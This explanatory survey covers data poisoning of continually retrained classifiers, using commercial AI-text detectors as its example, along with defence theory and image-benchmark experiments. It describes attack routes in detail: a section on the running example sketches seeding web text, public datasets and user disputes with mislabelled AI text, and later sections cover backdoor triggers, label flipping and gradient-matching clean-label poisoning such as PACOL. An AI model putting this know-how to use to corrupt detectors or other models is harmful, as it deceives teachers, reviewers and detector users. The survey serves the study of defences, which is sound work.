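# Data Poisoning of Continually Updated Classifiers and AI-Text Detectors

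## Text detectors, continual learning and data poisoning

A text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers use detectors to check student essays, and academic venues and review sites use them to keep out machine-generated submissions. New language models appear every few months and people's writing changes along with them, so the companies that sell detectors keep retraining them on new text, some of which may come from an adversary. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns, and a classifier that keeps learning is vulnerable to it at every update.

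No one seems to have published an experiment that deliberately poisoned a text detector that learns in this way. The evidence comes from theory, experiments on image benchmarks, text-detector experiments with other aims, and observations of real datasets and services. Applying a result from one of these settings to another requires inference, and some inferences are much safer than others.

### How text detectors work

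Developers train the best-known commercial text detectors, including Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, by supervised learning. They collect texts of known origin, label each one as human or AI, and adjust a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Emi and Spero (2024) describe one such procedure in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They start from about 28 million human documents, including reviews, books, news and student essays, all from 2021 or earlier to avoid labeling AI text as human. For each document in a starting sample, they prompt a language model to write a "mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the network cannot classify texts by topic or length alone. After a first round of training, they run the network over the human pool, pick out documents that it wrongly flags as AI, generate mirrors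 of those too, add both to the training set and train again, repeating the process until the model stops improving. The company reports that this cut the false-alarm rate, the share of human texts that a detector flags as AI, from 2.29% to 0.02% on held-out human text.

The cut-off date helps keep AI-generated text out of the human pool. If such a text got in, the network would correctly flag it, but the procedure would count the flag as a false alarm and could then add the text to the next training set as an example of human writing. Searching for hard examples tends to turn up mislabelled ones. A company that wants recent human writing has to give up the cut-off date and loses this protection.

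An older approach needs no labelled examples and scores a text by the probabilities that a language model assigns to its words. Perplexity measures how improbable the words are under the model. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A language model would most likely continue with "assistant", so using that word keeps perplexity low, while "detector" would raise it. Low perplexity that varies little across the document (low "burstiness") suggests that a machine wrote the text. Researchers call this approach zero-shot detection, which *Who Wrote This?* (2024) defines as detection without training on paired human and AI samples. If the model that wrote the text is unknown, the detector may have to use probabilities from a surrogate model.

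Emi and Spero point out that zero-shot detection fails on human texts that language models saw in training, such as the Declaration of Independence. It also struggles when the surrogate is much weaker than the model that wrote the text. GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023. In *GPTZero*, the company's technical report, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the probabilities of two language models, on texts from four recent models including GPT-5.2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 41.9% of the AI essays and none of the AI scientific abstracts. They ran it with versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and they sell a competing product, so these results probably don't show zero-shot detection at its best. A zero-shot detector has no labelled training set for an attacker to poison.

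### How accurate they are now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. Its human corpus holds 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, split evenly among blogging, fiction and scientific writing, and all written before ChatGPT's release. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one piece imitating the author's style, based on five sample passages, and another on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words. This produced 297 style imitations and 297 plainly prompted pieces.

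| Detector | Human texts flagged (of 495) | Plainly prompted AI texts missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 (0.7%) | 32 (11%) | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (18%) | 29 |

The detectors rarely miss plainly prompted text, but their average miss rate on imitations (the share of AI texts that a detector passes as human) is about 13%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, though 33 passages is a small sample. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero can return, as misses. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations to 6.1% and GPTZero's to 8.8%. Epoch AI's page describes GPTZero as a perplexity tool, which GPTZero says is out of date, but this does not affect the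 counts.

The test covered only style imitation. Another way to evade detection is to use a humaniser, a tool that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors take it for human writing. Published results on humanisers conflict. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that GPTZero missed around half or more of such texts in most genres, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low. Adam and colleagues report nearly the reverse, with GPTZero catching 93.5% and Pangram 49.7% of 1,000 AI texts altered by paraphrasing techniques and nine humaniser services. The two studies used different detector versions and different humanising tools. GPTZero also trains on output from humaniser services, and the services in its test seem to come from the same list. Both results could be right, in which case a detector's accuracy against a humaniser depends a good deal on whether the humaniser's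 output was in its training data.

### Why detectors need updates

The same is true, to a lesser degree, of new language models. Sohail, Zan and colleagues note that existing detection methods often lose accuracy on unseen models and go out of date because they are static. Emi and Spero found in 2024 that GPTZero and Originality.ai performed poorly on GPT-4, and suggested that one reason might be that GPT-4 was too recent for the detectors' training sets. A year later, GPTZero announced that an August update had raised its detection rate for GPT-5 to over 97%. Human writing also changes, and around the same time GPTZero began training on human text with edits from grammar-correction apps.

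However, a detector does not fail every time a new language model is released. Emi and Spero measured at least 99.6% detection on seven open models that were absent from Pangram's training data. Several of the seven are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 or Mistral, and related models were already in the benchmark, so this was an easier test than a new generation of models would be. There is still good reason to update a detector periodically, but not after every release.

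As a running example, suppose a company updates its text detector every quarter, using human text from the web, output from new language models, and submissions whose writers disputed the verdict. This is close to real practice. Adam and colleagues write that GPTZero regularly collects public datasets of human and AI text, generates more AI text with models from the main providers, and lets users dispute predictions. GPTZero clusters the disputed documents to decide what data to gather next. It is less clear whether GPTZero also trains on those documents. In the example, the company trains on a disputed document, with a corrected label, whenever it accepts the complaint.

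### Continual learning

The company could keep every text it has used and retrain on all of it each quarter. This works, but storage and computing costs grow with each update, and the company may not be allowed to keep what its users submit. Continual learning instead trains one model on a sequence of datasets, with little or no access to the earlier ones. Each dataset is called a task, which for the example company is one quarter's text.

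The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks when a model trains on later ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that training on task B changes whichever parameters reduce the error on B, including those that task A depended on. Because no data from A are present, the training error does not reflect the damage to A. In the example, the third-quarter update would train the detector to recognise text from the newest models, but the detector would begin to pass essays from first-quarter models, which students may still be using.

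Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, describe a balance between two properties. Stability is the ability to retain old knowledge and plasticity the ability to learn from new data. A model that never changes is perfectly stable and useless against new language models. They sort the methods for keeping the balance into three families:

- Regularisation-based methods work out how much each parameter mattered for earlier tasks and penalise changes to the important ones. They store no old data, but they have trouble with difficult datasets.
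- Replay-based methods mix samples of earlier tasks into the new training data. The samples can be stored originals or imitations from a generative model. In deep generative replay, current data typically get a weight of one divided by the number of tasks so far, so a fifth quarter's text would count for a fifth of the training objective.
- Architecture-based methods give each task its own sub-network within the larger model, so that learning one task hardly touches the parameters of another. The price is a more complex model.

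The regularisation method that comes up most often is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. When the model trains on a new task, EWC minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{\text{old},i})^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task. The sum runs over every parameter $i$ and multiplies the squared difference between its present value $\theta_i$ and its value after the old task, $\theta^{*}_{\text{old},i}$, by an importance weight $F_i$. $\lambda$ sets how much the old tasks count relative to the new one, so a larger $\lambda$ favors stability over plasticity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value and is stiffer for parameters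 that mattered more. With $\lambda = 2$, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if its importance is 10 but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.1, so training will mostly move the less important parameters.

The weights $F_i$ come from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, computed on the old data. They measure how much the network's output would change if each parameter moved slightly (van de Ven, 2025, *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*). In Bayesian terms, what the model learned from the old data serves as the prior for the new data. The exact prior is intractable, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centered on the old parameters and ignores interactions between parameters.

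EWC works, at least on small image benchmarks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task. An equal penalty on changes to every parameter preserved the first task but left the network unable to learn the next one properly. With EWC, the network learned the new task and kept the old. Van de Ven divided CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. Final accuracy averaged 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with it. His network had a separate output layer for each task. A text detector would not have this advantage, because essays do not come labeled with the generation of models that may have written them. The shuffled digits are a closer analogy to text detection because the possible answers stay the same while the inputs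 change. Liu and Ditzler call this setting domain-incremental learning. A few research groups have since built continually updated text detectors.

The formula has no term for the quality of the old data, so the penalty limits changes to parameters learned from a bad quarter's data just as strongly as it would if the data had been good.

### Data poisoning

Poisoning interferes with training, while evasion alters an input at the time of use so that an unchanged model misjudges it. Humanisers and style imitation are forms of evasion because they get a student's AI-written essay past the detector without changing the detector. But if the detector's developer later collects that essay from the web as an example of human writing, it becomes a mislabelled training sample, whether or not anyone intended it to.

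An attacker may want to damage a detector's overall accuracy, making it so unreliable that the company has to withdraw it. A narrower aim is to make the model forget one task, so that the detector stops recognising the output of one generation of language models while its results on everything else stay normal. Or the attacker may want a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a hidden pattern, the trigger, is present. For a text detector, the trigger could be an odd turn of phrase that makes it classify any essay as human-written. Liu and Ditzler also list attacks that need no trigger and make the model misjudge particular inputs chosen in advance.

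The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, which uses samples with the wrong label. With only two classes, each flipped sample trains the classifier toward the opposite of the truth. The attacker can flip labels at random or search for the flips that do the most harm. Clean-label poisoning uses altered samples whose labels still look correct, so a person who checks them finds nothing wrong. An attacker can shift every pixel in an image by an amount too small to see, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. When Adam and colleagues attacked their own detector to test it against evasion, they therefore had to use its gradients to find the most important words and replace them with substitutes that kept the text fluent. A clean-label attack on a text detector would presumably face the same constraint, so results from images may not apply to text.

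How much an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture and training method but not the weights. GPTZero keeps its architecture secret but has published the rough make-up of its training data, so an outside attacker would start somewhere between black-box and grey-box. Writers on text detection also use these terms in another sense. Emi and Spero call DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, a white-box method, meaning that its user knows which language model generated the text.

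In the running example, the company labels texts largely by where they came from, so an attacker can poison the training data without breaking into anything or changing a label. The attacker can publish AI-generated articles under human names on websites where the company collects human text. The company generates most of its AI text itself, but it also downloads public collections of model output, and an attacker can upload one with human passages or doctored samples mixed in. An attacker with many accounts can also submit AI-generated essays, dispute every correct verdict, and count on the company to accept some of the complaints.

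## What theory says about defending a learner that keeps training

An obvious precaution for the example company is to reject any new sample that looks unlike the text it already has. Theorists have worked out how well such filters protect learners far simpler than a neural text detector, and which attacks make any guarantee of protection impossible. These learners are simple enough that theorists can calculate how much effort an attack takes.

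### A filter that moves with the data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a system that looks for unusual network traffic. It represents each request to a web server as a point and raises an alarm if the point is more than $r$ from the mean of the points it has accepted. Because traffic changes, it updates the mean each time it accepts a point. The attacker wants the system to accept a malicious request that lies outside this radius. They know the current mean and can add points but can't alter existing ones.

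The attacker's best strategy is to submit points at distance $r$ from the current mean, in the direction of the malicious request. Each point passes the filter and pulls the mean slightly towards that request, and the filter moves with the mean.

Suppose the system starts from 1,000 honest points and then receives only poison. If it averages everything it has ever accepted, the first poisoned point moves the mean by about $r/1000$, but once it holds 5,000 points each new one moves the mean by only $r/5000$. After $i$ poisoned points on top of $n$ honest ones, the mean has moved by at most

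$$r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Moving it by $D$ radii therefore takes about $n(e^{D}-1)$ points, which is 1,718 for a distance of $r$ and about 19,100 for $3r$.

An all-time average also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. A system that has to keep up can hold the number of points fixed at $n$ by dropping an old point whenever a new one arrives. In the simplest version, each new point replaces one equal to the current mean. Every poisoned point then moves the mean by $r/n$, however many came before it, so with $n = 1{,}000$, 1,000 points move it by $r$ and 3,000 move it by $3r$. An attacker therefore needs fewer points to move this learner than to move the all-time average, and the gap grows with the distance. The all-time average takes 1.7 times as many points to move by $r$ and more than six times as many to move by $3r$. Every poisoned point passes the filter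 in both cases.

Other ways of discarding points do not help much. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average. Dropping the new point's nearest neighbour keeps the stored points varied, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations the mean still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points. On real web traffic, attackers had to overwrite at most 35% of the original training points to get their request accepted.

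Honest points help much more, because they pull the mean back. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of all new points, the expected displacement never exceeds $r\nu/(1-\nu)$. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by at most about $0.053r$ in expectation, however long the attack lasts, and moving it by $r$ would require half of all traffic. This bound holds only until the mean has moved far enough for the filter to reject some honest points, which weakens their pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule that the system stops updating and returns to a safe earlier state if the false-alarm rate passes a set limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the bound for the 5% attacker rises only to about $0.058r$.

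They tested this on recorded web traffic with 20 kinds of exploit. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, as the formula predicted. The shares are this low because all the exploits started less than $0.2r$ outside the boundary.

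The formula also assumes that the mean of honest data stays constant, but human writing changes over time. When the mean shifts, the company can't tell from that alone whether its users or an attacker caused it.

### Filters and guarantees for online classifiers

A text detector separates two classes, so research on online classifiers is a closer match. These classifiers take a small training step after every example. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A semi-online attacker knows the whole data stream in advance and cares only about the final model. A fully-online attacker sees only the data that has arrived so far and wants the model to do badly throughout. The paper's attacks did much better than attacks that ignored the order of the data.

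Anyone poisoning a text detector is closer to the fully-online attacker, since nobody knows next quarter's text. But the attacker's ignorance of future text may do little to protect the detector. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated poisoning as a control problem in which the attacker repeatedly plans ahead from the current state. Their attacks came close to optimal without knowledge of later data.

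Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, asked which filters can stop a semi-online attacker who knows the filter's rule. The learner is logistic regression, a linear classifier, and the attacker tries to move its parameters close to a chosen target. Limiting the size of the inputs hardly helps. With a simple attack, each tenfold reduction in the distance to the target takes the same number of extra points. A tighter limit increases that number but also throws out honest examples.

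They also considered an attacker who can submit examples but not label them, because an honest annotator assigns the labels. Each example pushes the parameters in a direction that depends on its features and its correct label. If the attacker can find small, correctly labelled examples that push towards the target, the simple attack works as before. If all the permitted examples lie in a convex region with no point in the target's direction, the model will never reach the target, however many the attacker submits. The example company does not have this protection for text from the web, because it labels that text by source.

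Wang and colleagues found the Slab defence the most promising filter. It measures how far a new example lies from the centre of its class along the line that joins the two class centres, and rejects the example if the distance is too large. The learner calculates the centres once, from clean data, so poisoned examples added later can't shift the filter. Filters worked well when the classes were far apart and the data had few dimensions, and less well otherwise. Human writing and a good AI imitation of it are probably not far apart. A fixed filter also goes out of date. One built on text from before ChatGPT would be hard to poison but might eventually reject ordinary new writing.

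A filter that stops known attacks may fail against the next one. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead calculate a certificate, which is an upper limit on the damage from any attack within a given set of rules. At each step there is a fixed probability that the new data point comes from the attacker, who has seen the current parameters $\theta$ and everything before them. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage at parameters $\theta$, and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the long-run average damage is at most

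$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

where the supremum runs over all parameter values and all poisoned points $z$ that the rules allow. To see why, call this limit $B$. The damage at each step is then at most $B$ plus the expected fall in $\lambda$ during that step. Over many steps these falls add up to the difference between the first and last values of $\lambda$, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps (provided $\lambda$ stays bounded).

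It is difficult to find a $\lambda$ that gives a usefully low limit. Bose and colleagues do so for mean estimation and linear classification by using quadratic functions. They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned, and all three kinds of attack did less damage than the certified limit. They also applied the method to a linear model that predicts how helpful a chatbot's answer is, using features from the pretrained language model BERT. This is the closest application of the certificates to a text detector. They leave extending the certificates to deep learning for future work.

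### A game between an attacker and a continual learner

The example company trains on a whole quarter's text at a time, not on one sample at a time. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse this case for regularisation-based methods. On task $t$, with dataset $D_t$ of $n_t$ samples, their learner chooses the parameters $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z\in D_t}\ell(w,z)+\frac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})$$

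Here $\ell(w,z)$ is the ordinary loss on sample $z$. The second term generalizes EWC's penalty by replacing the importance weights with the matrix $H_t$, which sets the penalty's strength in each direction.

Before an update, an attacker who knows the model and the new data may add a perturbation to the features and labels, with an average squared size of at most $M$. The attacker wants to raise the model's excess risk, which is its total loss on all tasks so far minus that of the best single model. The defender wants to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. It is also online, because the two sides play again at every task without access to earlier data. The defender can only choose $H_t$. An infinitely large $H_t$ freezes the model, which amounts to rejecting the task.

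Hu and Duan count an attack as defensible if the excess risk provably falls to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows. They call an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if that number stays fixed. A perturbation is unbounded if $M$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. A perturbation is shifted if it pushes the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if it is noise that averages to zero.

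| Poisoned tasks | Perturbation | Pattern | Provable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error falls to zero |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error falls to zero |

### Why frequent attacks rule out a guarantee

The proof needs only a learner that estimates a single number, $w^*$, from one noisy measurement per task. Its new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate, with weight $c_t$, and the new measurement, with weight $1-c_t$. A larger $H_t$ means a larger $c_t$. The attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement. If the learner starts from a guess $w_0$, its expected error after $T$ tasks is

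$$\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)\,(w_0-w^*-\Delta)$$

If the product of the weights stays above zero, the learner never fully discards its initial guess and fails even without an attacker. If the product shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$. No choice of $H_t$ avoids both problems. The poisoned measurements are exactly what a clean stream would produce if the true number were $w^*+\Delta$, so even a cleverer algorithm would fail without trusted data from elsewhere.

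If the noise is unbounded, an attacker can prevent averaging from removing it. Averaging $T$ measurements divides the variance of the noise by at most $T$, so if the attacker increases that variance in proportion to $T$, the variance of the average never shrinks to zero.

The theorem is narrower than the abstract's claim that no defence succeeds against such attacks. It covers only regularisation-based updates, and it shows only that some problems are indefensible. The attacker in the proof also poisons every task. An attacker who poisons one task in ten still counts as frequent, but the proof does not show that defence is impossible in that case. A model whose error settles at a small $\Delta$ instead of zero may still be usable.

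Even so, the frequent, bounded and shifted attack best fits a text detector. The noise is bounded because a label has only two possible values. The attack is frequent and shifted because AI-generated text enters the human pool every quarter and pushes the classifier in much the same direction each time.

The choice of $H_t$ also affects how much weight each task gets, as in the moving mean. The version of EWC that Hu and Duan use as a baseline strengthens the penalty as tasks accumulate. In the one-number problem, this gives every task nearly equal weight, like the all-time average. A constant penalty gives the latest task the same weight every time, much like the moving mean with a fixed number of points. With a constant penalty, one poisoned task late in the sequence does more damage, but the learner recovers from it sooner.

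### Catching occasional poisoning

When the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the learner can try to find and discard them. Honest tasks usually leave the parameters close to where they were, so a large jump is suspicious. But the current task may be poisoned, or it may be honest and correcting damage from earlier poison. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification combines the last two updates into a score that doesn't depend on the model's state before them, so earlier damage doesn't affect it. In the one-number problem, the score is the gap between the two tasks' measurements. If the score is far above its recent average, the learner discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which of the two tasks was poisoned.

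For linear regression with $K$ poisoned tasks, they prove that the excess risk is of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of wrongly flagging honest tasks. With twice as many poisoned tasks, the learner needs four times as many tasks in total for the same bound. Some poison does get through. The threshold for the score rises with $\sqrt{T}$, so in a long sequence the attacker can hide larger perturbations, but each task's influence on the final model shrinks roughly as $1/T$ and the damage still fades.

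The proof assumes that the attacker changes only labels, that the learner knows the variance of the ordinary noise, and that all tasks share the same true parameters. The last assumption matters most for text, because a new generation of language models can create a gap between one quarter and the next without any attacker, and the learner might then discard the data it needs. There is also no gap for the learner to detect if an attacker has poisoned every quarter by the same amount from the start.

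Hu and Duan tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes. They split each into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of the tasks. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small neural network from scratch, and for CIFAR-100 they trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen, pretrained image model. The score flagged every poisoned task in both experiments. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of an unattacked learner.

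These were easy tests. The split was random, so all the clean tasks came from the same distribution and no ordinary change in the data could trigger a false alarm. The attack on CIFAR-100 was also crude, adding 10 to each of the 768 feature values of every training image in a poisoned task. The experiments suggest that the method can work on a nonlinear network, but they don't show whether it can distinguish poisoning from ordinary change.

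### Learning through constant noise

If the attacker poisons nearly every task, discarding the suspicious ones leaves almost nothing to learn from. When the poison is bounded noise that averages to zero, the learner can still average it out, so the attacker can only slow learning. The attacker does this most effectively by putting the whole noise budget into the direction in which the model is most sensitive. With the baseline version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a single direction about which the data provide little information can account for most of the remaining error.

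Hu and Duan's robust feature defence raises the penalty in the most exposed directions until the attacker gains equally from attacking any of them. In their bounds, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$ both with and without the defence. The defence reduces the constant that multiplies $1/T$, which they describe as faster convergence, and the size of the reduction depends on how the remaining error is spread across directions. The proof requires the learner to know $M$ and covers a special case in which the set of exposed directions never changes.

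In a CIFAR-100 experiment with every task open to attack, the defence lost less accuracy than ordinary EWC. The experiment also included iCaRL, a replay method that stores a few examples of each class. iCaRL had done better than EWC under occasional poisoning, which Hu and Duan attribute to the clean examples in its memory. It did much worse under constant poisoning, which they attribute to the lack of a penalty on parameter changes. Another reason may be that iCaRL refreshes its memory after each task, so when every task is poisoned, the stored examples probably are too. A company choosing between replay and regularisation would therefore want to know how often its data are poisoned, which is hard to find out.

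### Assumptions that a neural text detector does not meet

The convergence proofs are for linear models, but Hu and Duan give two reasons to expect the results to extend further. The weights of very wide neural networks change so little during training that the networks behave almost like linear models, and many continual learners freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear layer on top. A detector whose developer retrains the whole network fits neither description well. The developer could freeze most of the network to match the theory more closely, but the detector would then be worse at learning new features of new language models.

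The guarantees also depend on numbers that the company does not have. Bose and colleagues' guarantee requires the share of poisoned data, Kloft and Laskov's requires the attacker's share of traffic, and the robust feature defence requires a limit on the size of the perturbation. A company that collects text from the web can't observe any of these directly. It could guess, but the guarantee would fail if the attacker were stronger than expected. The size of a perturbation is also hard to define for text. The theory measures it as a distance between feature values, and rewording one sentence could change a network's features a lot or hardly at all.

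The impossibility argument depends much less on these assumptions. If all of a company's sources of human writing have always contained AI-generated text, the training data look the same as they would if people really wrote that way, so a larger network can't correct the problem. The company would need some text whose origin it can establish independently, and a cut-off date like Pangram's makes that possible only for older writing.

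## Experiments with poisoned updates that make a classifier forget

The proofs do not establish how much a small amount of poison harms a real neural network. Researchers have measured this on image classifiers, usually by trying to make the network forget something it learned in an earlier task. The easiest way to do so requires only wrong labels.

### Mislabelled samples of an old task

Liu and Ditzler start with a network that has learned a target task from clean data. Before a later update, the attacker mislabels some samples of the target task and mixes them into the new training set. The attacker flips each label if there are only two classes, or picks a wrong class at random if there are more. The attack doesn't require access to the model or a search for the most harmful flips.

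In ordinary training, many correctly labelled samples from the same task would outweigh the samples with flipped labels. A continual learner no longer has those correct samples when the later update arrives. The flipped samples may make up only 1% of the new data, but they are the only part that concerns the old task, and the network can fit them only by getting that task wrong. EWC's penalty resists this change, and replay adds imitations of the correct samples to the training data, so the remaining damage has to be measured.

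The weakness of label flipping is that anyone who looks at a handwritten zero labelled "1" can see the mistake.

### Copying the effect of a wrong label

Liu and Ditzler's main attack, PACOL, leaves every label correct. A sample influences training only through its gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on that sample fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Two samples with the same gradient therefore have the same effect on a training step, even if they look nothing alike. So the attacker takes a sample $x_{\text{new}}$ of the current task, keeps its correct label $y_{\text{new}}$, and looks for a slightly altered version $x_{\text{adv}}$ such that

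$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\,x_{\text{adv}},\,y_{\text{new}})\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\,x_{\text{old}},\,\tilde y_{\text{old}}),\qquad \|x_{\text{adv}}-x_{\text{new}}\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $x_{\text{old}}$ is a sample of the target task, $\tilde y_{\text{old}}$ is its flipped label, and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

A classifier with a single weight $w$ shows how a flipped label can cause forgetting. It gives a sample $x$ the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$ of belonging to class 1, and the gradient of its cross-entropy loss is $(p-y)\,x$, where $y$ is the label. When $w = 1$, the classifier correctly gives an old class 1 sample at $x = 2$ a probability of 0.88. If the attacker flips the sample's label to 0, the gradient is $0.88\times 2 = 1.76$. One training step with a learning rate of 0.5 then lowers $w$ to 0.12 and the probability to 0.56, which is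 close to guessing.

A sample at $x = -2$ with the label 1 has the gradient $(0.12-1)\times(-2)$, which is also $+1.76$, so it would do the same damage. But the attacker has to start from a sample from the current task. Suppose this sample is at $x = 0.5$, labelled 1, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.3. Its gradient starts at $-0.19$, and the closest the attacker can bring it to $+1.76$ is $-0.09$, at $x = 0.2$. The gradient is still negative, so the poisoned sample still raises $w$, but more slowly than the clean one would have.

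In this model, limiting the perturbation also limits the damage. Adding more inputs helps the attacker less than one might expect, because the gradient in a linear classifier is always a multiple of the sample. A barely changed image therefore gives a gradient along nearly the same line as the original image does.

Deep networks give an attacker more scope to poison updates with small changes to images. Pixel changes too small to notice can greatly alter the features that earlier layers compute, which is also why evasion attacks on images work. Later layers respond to those features, so their gradients change too.

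A second reason may be that ordinary training on a new task already tends to change a network in ways that are especially harmful to the old one. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained deep networks on a new task with clean data and no protection against forgetting. They then compared the change in the parameters with the directions in which the loss on the old task rises most steeply. Nearly 10% of the change, measured by squared length, lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions. They estimated that a random change of the same size would have done about a thousandth of the harm. The pattern appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. In their analysis of simplified networks, this alignment with the steepest directions is lowest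 with one layer and jumps when a second is added.

If this holds more widely, the attacker of a deep network only has to strengthen a tendency that training on clean data already produces. Imperceptible changes may not be enough to do so, particularly against a learner with some protection.

PACOL searches for $x_{\text{adv}}$ by adjusting the pixels in small steps that bring the two gradients closer together, and pulling back any pixel that passes the limit. A match holds only for the current parameters, which change during training. After 40 steps, the attacker therefore trains their own copy of the model on the poisoned samples and starts matching again, for ten or fifteen rounds in all. Liu and Ditzler derive the method for a single training step without a penalty or replay, then test it against learners that use one or the other.

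### How much the network forgets

The test sequences have five tasks each. Task 1 is the target, and the poison makes up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data for tasks 4 and 5. In Rotation MNIST, every task contains the same ten handwritten digits, rotated to a different angle. In Split MNIST, the network must distinguish a different pair of digits in each task. Split SVHN follows the same design with photographed house numbers, and Split CIFAR with pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. PACOL may change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range when the learner uses EWC, and by up to about 6% when it uses generative replay.

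The table gives the accuracy on clean test images from task 1 after the network has trained on all five tasks. The PACOL figures are for a white-box attacker.

| Data and learner | Poisoned share | No attack | PACOL | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST, EWC | 5% | 63.2% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| Rotation MNIST, generative replay | 5% | 93.3% | 83.4% | 16.5% |
| Split MNIST, generative replay | 1% | 87.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
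| Split MNIST, generative replay | 5% | 87.1% | 65.7% | 4.3% |
| Split SVHN, generative replay | 5% | 71.0% | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Split CIFAR, generative replay | 3% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Label flipping does much more damage than PACOL in every row, and on Split MNIST it does more than make the network forget. Liu and Ditzler describe each of those tasks as a choice between two digits, so a network that had only forgotten task 1 would score about 50% by guessing. A score of 4.3% means the network can still tell the digits apart but has learned to give the opposite answer. PACOL never lowers the score below the level of guessing.

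Some of the effects are very small. On Split CIFAR, PACOL lowers accuracy by two points at 3% poison, and at 1% neither attack lowers it by more than a point and a half. With EWC on Rotation MNIST, 1% poison leaves task-1 accuracy at 59.7% (PACOL) or 60.8% (label flipping), and both error ranges overlap that of the unattacked result. The strong results at 1% come from experiments with generative replay.

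That is surprising, because replay is meant to preserve what the network learned from task 1. With the usual weighting, the new data count for only a fifth of the training objective by the fifth task, so 1% poison accounts for about 0.2% of it. Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than the regularisation methods. However, they used different networks for the two kinds of learner, and the EWC learner had already forgotten much of task 1 without any attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay. Replay could plausibly add to the damage, because in standard generative replay the previous version of the classifier labels the generated samples. If the fourth update has made it mislabel task 1, the fifth update will train on those wrong labels.

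In *Continual Poisoning of Generative Models to Promote Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kang et al. (2022) target the generator's weakness more directly. They mislabel samples and add a pattern that varies from image to image, which generative models reproduce poorly. They report more forgetting, while accuracy on the current task stays high.

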